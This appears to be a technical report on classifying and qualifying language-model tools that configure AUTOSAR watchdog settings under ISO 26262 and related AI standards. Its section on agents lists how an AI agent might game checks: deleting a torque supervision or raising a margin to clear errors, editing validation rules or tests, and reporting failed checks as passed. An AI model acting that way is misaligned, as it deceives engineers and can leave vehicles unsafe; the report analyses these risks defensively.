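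A stricter definition of success can reduce the success rate considerably. Hammad and colleagues cite work by Sevenhuijsen and others (2025), who had ten language models write C code for three safety-critical modules at the truck maker Scania. An attempt succeeded only if a verification tool could prove that the code met its formal specification. This happened in 540 of 800 attempts for one module, but in only 59 and 46 of 800 for the other two. The study tested code rather than configuration, and its models are older, but the large differences between modules suggest that a result for one AUTOSAR module may not apply to another.

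The study by Samy and colleagues is the closest in the table to the torque supervision. A more demanding experiment would start with the requirement to reset within 150 milliseconds. The runnable's period would be in one file and the hardware watchdog's timeout in another, and the prompt would not contain the finished values. The researchers would compare the model's answer with an engineer's independent calculations, then load the configuration onto an ECU and stop the torque runnable. This would test whether the model finds the information and whether the resulting watchdog protects the driver.

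### What vendors and research projects offer

Commercial configuration tools now use language models despite these gaps in the evidence. Vector advertises AI agents in DaVinci Configurator Classic that help users understand and configure the basic software and the RTE, and lists AI-assisted workflows among the highlights of version 6. It expects them to solve configuration problems and take over repetitive tasks while engineers keep "full control".

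The product page does not name the language model behind these features, give an error rate, or specify which changes an agent can make without asking. These details matter to the steering supplier. An agent that explains why two settings conflict leaves the decision to the engineer, but one that applies a fix could clear an error message by raising a margin.

According to ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI-gestützte Entwicklung von Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), more than 50 companies and research institutions are working together in the European project AI4SDV to build an open, AI-supported toolchain for developing and verifying vehicle software.

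A supplier can test a tool on a finished project instead of waiting for published figures. The team deletes the values that the safety requirements depend on. It also has to remove old copies of the configuration and the generated C files, because an agent may find the answers there. The tool's agents then fill in the missing values, and the team compares the results with the approved values and counts the configurations that are completely correct.

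## Classifying a generative AI tool under current standards

Even a good result in such a trial wouldn't determine how the steering supplier has to classify the tool under ISO 26262. The 2018 edition has no rule specific to generative AI, but Clause 11 of Part 8 covers software tools that a team uses to develop a system or its hardware or software elements. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, applies the clause to tools for training AI models. It also covers a language model that drafts watchdog settings. The supplier therefore rates the model's tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD) as it would for the watchdog generator, and uses the two ratings to determine the tool confidence level (TCL). Because the ratings depend on how the tool is used, the same model can be TCL1 in one task and TCL3 in another.

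### What counts as a malfunction

A generator malfunctions when it departs from its specification, but a language model has no specification that determines the right margin. Its vendor could argue that a wrong margin is normal behaviour because the model produced likely text, as designed. If the supplier accepted this argument, hardly anything would count as a malfunction and almost every use would be TI1.

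The supplier therefore has to specify what the output should achieve, such as five settings that meet the 150-millisecond requirement, and treat every departure from it as a malfunction. If an engineer gives the model the wrong period for the torque runnable, the mistake is the engineer's. If the request is ambiguous, it is safer to count a wrong answer as a malfunction, because the team then has to plan a check for it. Nobody can list what might go wrong inside a language model, so the more practical way to find malfunctions is the artifact-based method of Wildmoser and colleagues, which applies guide words to the output.

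Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk from the operating-system vendor Wind River, objects that AI results are probabilistic and lack the predictability expected in qualification processes. This is a serious difficulty for qualification but less of one for classification, because TD depends on how likely the team is to catch a wrong margin, whatever kind of tool produced it. Because the results vary, checking one output provides no evidence about a later one, so the team has to check every output it uses.

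Guo expects AI training tools to be TD3, because it is almost impossible to tell by examining an image-recognition network whether it is correct. Although the language model is just as hard to inspect, the watchdog configuration it produces is much easier to judge, because it is a handful of readable numbers that an engineer can calculate independently.

### Answering questions about the standard

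Suppose an engineer asks a model whether a post-build value needs protection against memory faults and gets the answer that Annex C has no specific rule. This is true of configuration data, but if the project treats its post-build values as calibration data, ISO 26262 highly recommends error-detecting codes at ASIL D. The answer might also cite a nonexistent clause or quote the outdated 2011 edition.

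The tool impact depends on what the engineer does with the language model's answer. Guo similarly classifies a simulator as TI1 if developers use it for a quick check before testing everything on the hardware, but as TI2 if it replaces some of the hardware tests. TI1 is defensible for the language model if the team uses it only to find the right clause and then bases its decision on the clause itself. If the engineer leaves out the error-detecting code because of the model's answer, the use is TI2. If, in addition, nobody reads the clause, the use is TD3 and therefore TCL3.

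An engineer can detect a false statement about a clause by checking the standard. An omission is harder to detect, since the engineer may not know that another clause applies. A team that has prepared its own list of required activities from the standard could claim TD1 for both errors. The use would then be TCL1 even if an assessor insisted on TI2.

### Drafting settings that an engineer enters

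In the second use, the model proposes the watchdog settings and an engineer types them into the configuration tool. The draft may contain a wrong value, omit a supervision, use the wrong unit or name the wrong checkpoint. This use is TI2 even though the model never touches the file, because a margin of 10 can still reach the car if the engineer copies it. The TD rating accounts for the possibility that the engineer detects the error.

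How well an engineer's review detects errors depends largely on the order of work. An engineer who calculates the margin from the 150-millisecond requirement before seeing the draft will almost certainly notice an incorrect value of 10. Together with the test that stops the torque runnable, this review supports TD1 and TCL1 for the dozen or so values that the requirement depends on. If the engineer only reads the draft and finds it plausible, the review supports TD2 at best, which results in TCL2. If nobody can say what the engineer compared the draft with, the rating is TD3, which results in TCL3.

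Charrier concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the qualification standard changes. But Clause 11 gives no automatic credit for having one, and a person who has approved 99 correct drafts may not check the hundredth closely. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper on language models in safety engineering, Thomas and Wagner (2026) examine both relying too heavily on such tools and rejecting them without good reason.

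The independent calculation also takes up much of the time that the draft was meant to save. For the most important values, the model therefore serves more as a check on the engineer's work than as a replacement for it.

### Writing ARXML for the generator

When the model writes the ARXML file itself, nobody has to look at each value on its way to the generator. The supplier needs a check for every kind of error that the file could contain:

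| Malfunction | Check | Defensible rating |
|---|---|---|
| The file breaks the XML schema, or a reference leads nowhere | Schema and reference checks | TD1 |
| The model changes a setting that it should have left alone | Comparison with the last approved file | TD1 |
| The torque supervision is missing from one watchdog mode | Comparison with a list of required supervisions | TD1 |
| The minimum margin is 10 instead of 1 | Comparison with independently calculated values | TD1 |
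| A safety-related value that is on nobody's list is wrong | Review and functional tests | TD2 or TD3 |

The worst rating decides the result, so a model that may write the whole file is TCL2 or TCL3. A new ECU may also have no approved file to compare with, and then the rating in the second row gets worse too.

Guo suggests medium confidence in detecting a code generator's malfunction because the faulty code would very likely fail to compile. That reasoning applies to malformed ARXML but not to a wrong margin.

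The supplier can reach TCL1 by narrowing what the model is used for. A conventional program could accept from the model only the values on the list, insert them into an otherwise fixed file and reject everything else. The last row of the table would then no longer apply to the model, because the model couldn't write the values in that row. The compact formats described earlier make such a program fairly easy to build, although it must then be classified too.

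Guo also recommends changing how a tool is used to lower the level. In one example, a team trains a network with 500 images and tests it with another 500, which Guo rates TD3. Guo considers TD1 possible with far more images for both training and testing. More training images may improve the network, but only more test images help detect its remaining errors.

### Working as an agent

An agent edits the configuration, runs the validation and the generator, reads the error messages and tries again. It can make all the errors in the table above, and several more:

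- It deletes the torque supervision or raises a margin to clear an error message.
- It changes a validation rule or a test instead of the faulty setting.
- It runs the generator with options that the supplier never evaluated.
- It reports that a check has passed when the check failed or never ran.

The third error also invalidates the watchdog generator's TCL, which applies only to the settings that the supplier evaluated. The supplier can avoid this by generating the final code on a build server with fixed settings and taking evidence from the tools' logs rather than the agent's summary.

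The repair loop also weakens the checks as evidence. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong values, and the validation rejects 80 of them because they are out of range or conflict with another setting. If an engineer corrects those 80 from the requirements, 20 wrong values remain. If an agent instead keeps changing the 80 until the validation messages disappear, and finds the right value for 60, then 40 wrong values remain. The validation detects none of these 40, even though it detected 80% of the original errors.

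An agent that works freely is therefore rated TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. To defend a better rating, the supplier needs checks that the agent can neither change nor use to guide its repairs, such as the engineer's list of expected values and the test that stops the torque runnable. If these checks cover everything the agent may edit, the claim can be as strong as for a model that writes the file once. An exact comparison remains useful even if the agent learns that the comparison failed, because only the right value passes. A wrong value can more easily satisfy a rule such as "expected count − minimum margin ≥ 1".

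*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* proposes a chain of AI tools with very few human interventions, a concept it describes as mainly theoretical. The paper classifies every AI tool in the chain and relies on conventional checks, including static analysis and code coverage, to validate their output. Those two checks would not reveal a minimum margin of 10.

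### When the same model writes the checks

All the better ratings so far depend on checks that don't share the model's mistakes. Suppose the model believes that a minimum margin may be as large as the expected count. It proposes a margin of 10, and when an engineer asks it for a rule to check the margin, it writes

expected count − minimum margin ≥ 0

where the last sign and number should be ≥ 1. With 10 for both values, the result is 0 and the configuration passes. The supplier has two files that agree, but both contain the same misunderstanding.

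The supplier usually can't say how often this will happen, and TD3 covers cases where the team doesn't know. The table applies clause 11's definitions to the steering example. No standard prescribes these ratings for language models.

| Use | With independent checks | If the same model writes the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | TCL1 | TCL3 if decisions rely on the answers and on the model's list of required activities |
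| Drafting settings | TCL1 | TCL3 |
| Writing ARXML | TCL1 for listed values, TCL2 or TCL3 for the whole file | TCL3 |
| Working as an agent | TCL1 for listed values with protected checks, otherwise TCL3 | TCL3 |

The ratings in the right-hand column apply when the team uses the checks as the model wrote them. For a short rule, the team can recover the better rating if an engineer derives the limit from the requirement, corrects the rule and tries it on a file with a margin of 10.

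Using a second language model for the checks is better than using the same one twice, but both models may have learned the same mistake from the same documents. The supplier would need evidence, for instance from tests with planted errors, that the second model catches the first one's mistakes.

Validas recommends a similar approach for AI training. Training tools can often be TCL1, because later verification reveals their errors, but the verification tools should be TCL3 and the team should qualify them. For the steering project, this would mean distrusting the language model and putting the effort into qualifying the checker. Validas describes TCL1 as an instruction not to trust the tool and to manually verify everything it produces. "Manually" seems too strict, because an independent script can also support TD1. But Validas, which sells tool qualification, is right that these checks can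 cost more than qualifying a tool.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

Some standards bodies have begun to classify AI by how people use it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance, not requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) adopts it unchanged. According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

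The report's scope includes using AI to design and develop safety functions. As an example of a classification, it defines six usage levels, shown here with illustrations from a car:

| Level | Use of AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where the function can make automated decisions | A neural network sets the steering torque |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without automated decisions by the function | A neural network only diagnoses a torque sensor |
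| B1 | Only in development, where the developed function can make automated decisions | A language model configures the watchdog that resets the ECU |
| B2 | Only in development, without automated decisions by the developed function | A language model configures a function that only displays a fault |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with a possible indirect effect on it | An AI system changes how often the safety function has to act |
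| D | No effect on the safety function, because of sufficient separation | A voice assistant runs in a sandbox |

Validas places AI development tools in B1 and B2 but distinguishes them differently. It assigns AI to B1 if it influences code or tests that enter the product, and to B2 if it assists engineers. A model that writes ARXML would then be B1, and one that answers questions would be B2. In the report's own wording, however, the distinction concerns the function under development, not the autonomy of the tool. The watchdog resets the ECU automatically, so all four uses of the language model would be B1 when the watchdog is the function under development. The usage level therefore can't replace the TCL, which does distinguish between the four uses.

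The disagreement has little practical effect, because the report's table treats B1 and B2 alike. The technology class matters more there. In Class I, existing safety standards are sufficient to develop and review the AI technology. Class II needs additional methods, and no suitable methods are known for Class III. According to the report, deep-learning models, which include language models, will probably fall into Class II or III.

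For development tools, the supplier could argue for Class II because independent checks of the output make up for what nobody can show about the model's inner workings. Without those checks, Class III would be more accurate, and the report provides no approach for using Class III AI at levels A to C. The Class II argument therefore depends on the same evidence as the TD rating. The table also limits levels A to C to AI that learns offline, so a tool that keeps learning from the supplier's corrections during use would apparently need a separate justification.

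The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a multi-part technical specification that will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", and engineers are to apply the document together with the safety standard for their field. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on its committee draft on April 11, 2026.

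The draft could fill the most obvious gap. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a slide deck from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-related systems, mentions an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The slides give only the appendix's subject, so suppliers can't yet base a classification on it.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 covers

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI that becomes part of the vehicle, such as a network that recognises lane markings. According to its scope, it "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods", such as a language model used as a tool in a steering project.

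The provisions on tools in ISO/PAS 8800 concern the tools that people use to build AI components. *Tool Management for Compliance* gives data-labelling tools as an example and explains that ISO/PAS 8800 requires confidence in such tools, for which clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 provides a suitable method. If a labelling program marks a shadow as a lane line, the error can end up in the trained network. The watchdog configuration contains no trained network, even if a language model wrote it, so the supplier has to apply clause 11 directly.

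A follow-up standard on general requirements, ISO 8800-2, is at a very early stage. ISO registered the proposal on March 3, 2026. Its scope again covers vehicle systems that use AI, so it probably won't settle how to classify a configuration tool either.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

The third edition could change clause 11. Comments on the second working draft of Part 8 closed on March 3, 2026, according to ISO. The ballot on the next stage, a Draft International Standard, opened on October 14, 2026, and ends on January 6, 2027. ISO also has a Draft International Standard of Part 6, on software, but still listed Part 7 as a working draft in June 2026.

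The publication date is uncertain. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update*, from July 2026, gives this timetable:

| Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Second draft | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Draft International Standard | Fourth quarter of 2027 |
| Final draft | First quarter of 2028 |
| Publication | Second quarter of 2028 |

The ballot on Part 8 began about a year before Omnex expected a Draft International Standard. Omnex may have been too pessimistic, and if so, Ward's estimate of publication in late 2027 looks more likely. But Omnex's "second draft" falls in the same quarter as the current ballot, so Omnex may mean this draft and expect another ballot in 2027. Publication in 2028 would then still be plausible.

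Public accounts of the new edition mostly discuss AI inside vehicles. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL expected the committee to adapt Part 6 to machine learning, extend Annex C to cover machine learning configuration and add guidelines on training data. The changes to Annex C could matter to the steering supplier, since it also governs ordinary configuration data. Omnex lists gaps such as neural network validation and handover between car and driver, but mentions no rule for AI development tools.

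ISO's published scope for the new Part 8 still lists "confidence in the use of software tools" and doesn't mention AI. The full draft may contain a rule on generative tools, so a supplier with access to it should read clause 11 before planning a long project.

Even a new rule would not automatically apply to current work, because the draft's scope exempts systems and components already under development when the new edition appears. It does cover later changes to systems released before then. If the supplier starts a steering ECU now, it can classify its language model under the 2018 edition, but its customer may still ask for the newer rules.

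## Qualifying a generative AI tool or relying on checks around it

A language model that writes whole ARXML files is TCL2 or TCL3, and an agent that edits them freely is TCL3. To use either one, the steering supplier can try to qualify the model or add independent checks until the use is TCL1. With the second option, the safety argument depends on the checks, so they need most of the scrutiny.

### The four methods applied to a language model

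Clause 11 has no special rule for language models, so the supplier may use any of the four qualification methods, but each is hard to apply.

Confidence from use requires an unchanged tool and a systematic record of its errors. If a supplier uses a model over the internet, the provider may replace it. In the railway experiment by Ma and colleagues, two related models had very different success rates, so experience with one version is weak evidence about the next. The supplier can keep the model unchanged by running it on its own computers and keeping the files.

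The error record is harder to compile, because people often correct a model's mistakes immediately and never report them. *Between the Commits* (2026) analyses transcripts of sessions in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote code. Of 105 code-generation events, 15 introduced errors that disappeared before the code entered the project's version history. Eight were errors in tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update a test. A supplier that wants to rely on past use would therefore have to log every draft, including those that an engineer corrected or threw away.

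Evaluating the development process requires the developer's cooperation, and developers of commercial models often disclose little about their training data or changes between versions. Even with full access, an auditor would find no requirement about watchdog margins to trace, because the process is for building a general-purpose model. The company that builds a configuration tool around the model is easier to evaluate, because an auditor can examine the prompts it writes, the documents it selects for the model and its tests of each release.

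Validation needs a defined range of inputs. For the watchdog generator, the supplier could test the limits of every parameter, but a requirement in ordinary language has no such limits. The supplier could replace free text with a form that has fields for the runnable's period, the reset time and the hardware watchdog's timeout, but a simple formula could then calculate the margin without a language model. Alternatively, the model could find the three numbers in the requirements documents and a conventional program could do the calculation. The supplier would then have to validate only whether the model finds the right numbers.

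Developing a generative AI tool to a safety standard seems out of reach for now. Under Part 6 of ISO 26262, a team derives a design from requirements and verifies it unit by unit, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody designed individually. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that regulators and AI experts have to adapt the standards first. One of its suggestions is to require monitoring of the model's confidence during code generation. This would help when the model is uncertain, but a model that has learned a wrong rule for margins may well propose 10 with high confidence.

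Most of the evidence would therefore have to come from validation.

### Repeatable output can still be wrong

A tool is repeatable if the same input always produces the same output. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier research, cites two studies in which repeated runs gave different results. The supplier can remove most of this variation by fixing the model's weights, the prompt and the software, and by always selecting the highest-scoring token. Small differences may remain because graphics cards can add numbers in a different order when they process several requests together, which affects rounding. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding can change which one is selected.

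The supplier can make the build repeatable more easily by storing the ARXML file that the model wrote. The generator then reads the same file every time, even if the model would now produce a different one.

Fixing the model's settings does not make the generated file correct. The model can still propose a minimum margin of 10 a hundred times in a row, even if 10 is wrong. Fixed settings can also hide a problem, since getting 1 in some runs and 10 in others would give the engineer a reason to look closer.

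Repeatability also applies only to identical input. In the simulator experiment by Lebioda and colleagues, far fewer configurations were error-free after the researchers shuffled the requirements. A supplier that has shown its model to be repeatable for one document therefore still doesn't know how the model will respond if a customer reorders that document.

### How many trials a validation needs

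Suppose a tool fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for the failure rate at 95% confidence, the supplier looks for the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate is below about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
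| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 60 successful AUTOSAR runs described earlier consisted of 20 tasks run three times each. The second row would apply if the runs were independent, but a model that can do a task once can probably do it again. Counting only the 20 distinct tasks gives a limit of 13.9%. The right figure is between the two, depending on how much the repetitions differed.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, faced the same problem with an AI code reviewer. One version made no errors in 178 claims, but Kwon declined to derive an upper limit on the error rate because the trials weren't independent. The experiment used only eight cases, and if each counted as one trial, the limit would be about 31%.

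A tool with a fairly high failure rate can also produce a clean result in a small test. In *Between the Commits*, 4 of 105 events (3.8%) introduced an error in the code itself. A configuration model that failed at this rate would have about a 10% chance of passing all 60 of 60 independent trials (0.962⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10).

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the supplier needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 if one trial fails. At 65 seconds per run, the average in the AUTOSAR experiment, 2,995 runs take about 54 hours of computing time, which is manageable. Working out the expected answers takes much longer. If an engineer needs 15 minutes for each one, the total is about 750 hours, or almost 19 weeks of full-time work.

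The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose only 1% of them, about 30, contain an abstract requirement such as the 150-millisecond reset time. If none of those 30 fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for that kind of requirement is still about 9.5%, even though the overall limit is 0.1%. The result also applies to only one version of the model with one set of prompts, so an update may mean repeating the trials.

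ISO 26262 doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate for a tool. If a tool got 1 in 1,000 sets of watchdog settings wrong, a supplier that generated 500 sets would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong set (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). A team that relied on validation alone would therefore need to show a much lower rate for ASIL D settings, which would take far more trials.

### Letting the model propose and a checker decide

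The alternative is to leave the model unqualified and give a conventional program the power to reject its output. Suppose the model gets 1 in 20 sets of watchdog settings wrong, and the checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the wrong ones. The chance that a wrong set gets through is

1/20 × 1/1,000 = 1/20,000

To show the same rate for the model alone, the supplier would need almost 60,000 trials without a failure. In the steering project, the arrangement could look like this:

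1. An engineer writes rules for the safety-related values and stores them where the model can't change them.
2. The model proposes values in a compact format.
3. A conventional program rejects any setting that is not on the agreed list and inserts the others into the ARXML file.
4. A checker on the build server reads the values back from the generated C file and applies the rules.
5. An engineer approves the result, and testers stop the torque runnable on the finished ECU.

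The checker's tool impact is TI2 because it could let a wrong value pass. If later steps are unlikely to catch its mistakes, the supplier has to qualify it. Qualification is ordinary work because the checker has a specification and a limited set of rules. For each rule, the team can test a value just inside the limit, a value just outside it and a missing value. A deterministic checker will also give the same result every time it reads the same file.

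The arrangement saves the most work when the rules apply to many configurations. For a single ECU, an engineer could calculate the dozen values and enter them directly, but a supplier that builds 30 variants can write the rule for the margin once and apply it to all of them.

*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the French railway-safety company CLEARSY tried the approach on a similar problem, validating data for the European Train Control System (ETCS). ETCS software depends on large amounts of data about each line, such as speed limits and the positions of trackside transmitters, and wrong data can be as dangerous as wrong code. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS supervision went through a set of points at 165 km/h instead of 100. French accident investigators later recommended that evaluations of ETCS data validation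 explicitly use testing, verification and formal-proof tools.

In CLEARSY's project, Claude drafted rules in a mathematical language and wrote much of the software for converting the data. A solver then checked the data against the rules. The solver is certified as a verification tool for software up to the highest railway safety level. The team applied 42 rules to a test dataset with planted errors. The data satisfied 28 rules and violated 7, and each violation matched a planted error. The other 7 rules had nothing to check.

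Lecomte and Germain describe one case in which the checks stopped a faulty file. Claude had written a scenario that looked correct, but the train simulator rejected it, apparently because two checksums were missing. The case shows that the model couldn't bypass the simulator. But missing checksums are easy to detect, so it is weak evidence that the checks would stop a wrong value that looks plausible. The project is still in progress, and CLEARSY has not yet published how many of Claude's drafts its reviewers rejected.

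Some teams put a simulation between the model and the human reviewer. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Volvo Cars. A language model writes a driving function, a simulator runs it through critical traffic situations, and the model receives a report and tries again. Engineers review the code only afterwards, because reviewing every attempt would take too much work. A watchdog margin of 10 would pass every scenario unless the simulation included a stopped runnable.

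### What the checker leaves open

A checker can reject only what its rules cover. Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from the ETCS specifications but can check only 43 of them with their track data. The others depend on details such as how the onboard computer behaves or exactly how a message is encoded. When the paper appeared, the team had written 22 of the 43, plus 60 rules of its own to check that the data were consistent. Counting all 82 would overstate how much of the specifications they cover.

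Even a small gap can outweigh the checker's other errors. In the calculation above, suppose that 2% of the wrong sets contain an error that no rule covers. The chance that a wrong set gets through is then

0.05 × (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00105

or about 1 in 950 instead of 1 in 20,000. A perfect checker would improve this only to 1 in 1,000. The supplier would gain much more by looking for missing rules. For example, a complete set of watchdog rules would not detect a model that marks the logging component's OS-Application as trusted.

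When a rule has nothing to check, the result can look like a pass. CLEARSY's solver reports the two cases separately, and a watchdog checker should do the same. If the model deletes the torque supervision, a rule about the margin of every supervision applies only to those that remain, so the checker doesn't report the deletion as a violation.

The rules themselves can be wrong. In CLEARSY's project, the language model drafted them, and some drafts confused positions along one section of track with positions on the whole line. CLEARSY relies on someone other than the designer to review each rule. The steering supplier would need a similar review and would also have to check the program that extracts values from the C file. CLEARSY's conversion software has no certificate, although its solver does.

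The checks around the model do not catch a wrong requirement, because the model, the rules and the test on the ECU all use the same wrong limit.

Finally, a model can satisfy simple rules without making the product safer. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant for automotive C and C++ code at the supplier AUMOVIO. They checked the code with programs that search for text patterns, such as a null-pointer test before the pointer is used. Code from their best version broke an average of 1.22 coding rules per C function, while AUMOVIO's production code broke 2.45.

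However, Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the generated code was better. The model added the same protective tests everywhere, while the engineers often left one out because another part of the program already ensured that the pointer was valid, which the checker couldn't detect. The engineers did better than every model on the C++ coding rules, which gave more weight to the company's own conventions, although one model broke slightly fewer of the C++ architecture rules. A watchdog rule that only compares two numbers can have the same weakness as the checker, so its limit should come from the steering requirement.

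### How well people review AI output

Most of these arrangements end with a person approving the result. There is still little research on how well people do this, and most of it concerns program code.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as written by a language model. Participants spent longer looking at the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they applied the same criteria with and without the label.

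The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found. The study therefore shows that a label can make reviewers spend more time, but not that it helps them catch more errors.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. In 14 coding sessions with an AI assistant, only 2 participants caught security problems the task hadn't mentioned. One immediately noticed that any user could change another user's profile. The other found a further problem by asking the assistant whether there were any. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with insecure code. Reviewing a watchdog margin poses a similar problem, because the configuration appears to work and the reviewer has to think of a situation nobody has mentioned.

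People also seem to overlook omissions. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) asked business users to assess AI-written data analyses. The users found none of the flaws consistently and missed some safety-critical ones altogether. They noticed wrong logic more often than missing elements. For example, most missed that an analysis of peak sales ignored the seasons, although they knew that seasons matter in marketing. Engineers would probably do better with a watchdog configuration, but a missing supervision is also an omission, and checking the file against a list of required supervisions would reveal it more reliably than just reading the file.

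A second language model is not a reliable substitute for a human reviewer. In the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending on the model and on whether the code contained a clue to the correct rule. Each experiment had only five functions, so these percentages are very rough. In one example, the code made aircraft maintenance due only after both a number of hours and a number of flights, when either should have been enough. That code looks correct to a reviewer who doesn't know the rule. The watchdog presents the same difficulty, because nothing in the C file shows that the ECU has to reset within 150 milliseconds.

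Developers may be cautious about AI output even when it scores well. Zinovyeva and colleagues tried their assistant with nine AUMOVIO developers for two weeks. Only one said that its code always followed the rules, while five said it did most of the time. The developers could start the checking function themselves, and some also used it on human-written code. These are survey answers, so they don't show how many errors anyone found.

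None of these studies measured how often professional engineers find a wrong value in an AI-written AUTOSAR configuration. A supplier that relies on review for a good TD rating would have to measure this by having its own engineers review configurations with planted errors, including at least one missing supervision.

A language model can save a lot of time even when experts review its output. Fraunhofer IESE (2025), a German research institute for software engineering, reports that extracting requirements from 16 standards took 17 days of work with a language model, including expert review of the model's errors, compared with 88 days without it. The institute produced this figure for its own tool, and it doesn't measure how many errors the experts missed.

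### The dispute over qualifying AI tools

Specialists disagree about whether to try to qualify a generative tool. Supporters start from clause 11, which concerns a tool's fitness for a stated use. A model that extracts three numbers from one customer's standard documents doesn't have to be good at anything else. The supplier may be able to run thousands of realistic trials if it keeps the version fixed and has a large archive of old projects with known answers.

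Validas, which sells tool qualification, is the most confident about applying clause 11 to AI tools, but its worked example is a program that calculates an AI model's accuracy from counts of right and wrong answers. Validas tests the program with typical and extreme counts, including zero. This is a good way to qualify a conventional checking program, but it doesn't show how to qualify a model that writes the configuration. Verifysoft, which sells test tools and training, subtitled its webinar *ISO 26262 Tool Qualification for AI Tools* "Feasible or Wishful Thinking?", so the question is evidently still open among practitioners.

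Others would assume nothing about the model's reliability and verify every output. Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development*, consider it almost impossible to use a model's results directly, because it can invent plausible content. Their workflow, derived from the literature, puts a formal model between the requirements and the code so that a program can check the design early, and it usually keeps a human expert involved. Zinovyeva and colleagues also want checks that the developer controls. They warn that a generator and a checker from the same family of models may miss the same defect. Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), contributed by the compiler vendor TASKING, recommends AI agents with a human in the loop to speed up verification without compromising certification.

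This position also has commercial backers. Amazon Web Services, where most of Zinovyeva's co-authors work, sells the platform their assistant runs on, and CLEARSY sells the solver that checks its railway data. The position is still the easiest to reconcile with clause 11, because the argument for TCL1 doesn't depend on how the model works.

The weakness of relying on checks around the tool is the amount of checking required. The European project AI4SDV hopes that AI will eventually support up to 80% of engineering tasks in vehicle software, according to Fraunhofer IESE (2026). Jan Reich, who heads the institute's safety engineering department, sees little point in developing software much faster if the safety case is finished months later. People couldn't check that much output by hand, so programs would have to do most of the checking.

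A third group prefers mathematical proof. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Claude write Java programs for three robot controllers, one of them a safety controller for an underwater vehicle. Conventional programs converted the Java into formal models, and three proof tools checked different properties. When a proof failed, Claude received instructions for correcting the code.

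| Procedure | Runs that passed all the proofs |
|---|---|
| One attempt without feedback | 0 of 30 |
| Feedback from the compiler and the conversion only | 0 of 15 |
| Feedback from the proof tools as well | 15 of 15 |

The successful runs needed two or three rounds. The middle row shows that repeated attempts were not enough without the proof results. A proof is also more reliable than a test in this kind of repair loop because it covers every case within the stated property, while a model may pass a test by chance.

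The proofs apply to the formal models, however, and Wei and colleagues have not shown that the conversion always preserves the meaning of the Java code or qualified the tool chain. They describe the result as evidence for an engineer to review, "not evidence to be trusted unexamined". Their method would need a new conversion for C, the language of AUTOSAR Classic software.

AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* advertises a commercial version of the idea, GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification. The article appeared in November 2026 under the headline "No One Should Trust AI to Write Their Code". AdaCore sells both GNAT Foundry and the proof tools, so the warning also promotes its own products.

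For the torque supervision, independent checks of every value are the most practical choice. The requirement reduces to a few inequalities, and a small program can check them completely for a given configuration. Formal proof is more useful if the model also writes program code, because code has far too many possible runs to test each one. Qualifying the model makes sense mainly where its output is hard to check, but in those cases the expected answers needed for validation are also the hardest to produce.

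### Certificates for AI tools

A certificate for a generative tool might seem to settle the dispute, but several certificates that sound relevant cover something else:

| Certificate or programme | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TÜV certificate for Coco | A conventional tool that measures test coverage, up to ASIL D |
| TÜV certificate for Qorix Developer | Conventional configuration tools for the Adaptive Platform, up to ASIL B |
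| TÜV Rheinland audits under ISO/PAS 8800 | AI systems that become part of a vehicle |

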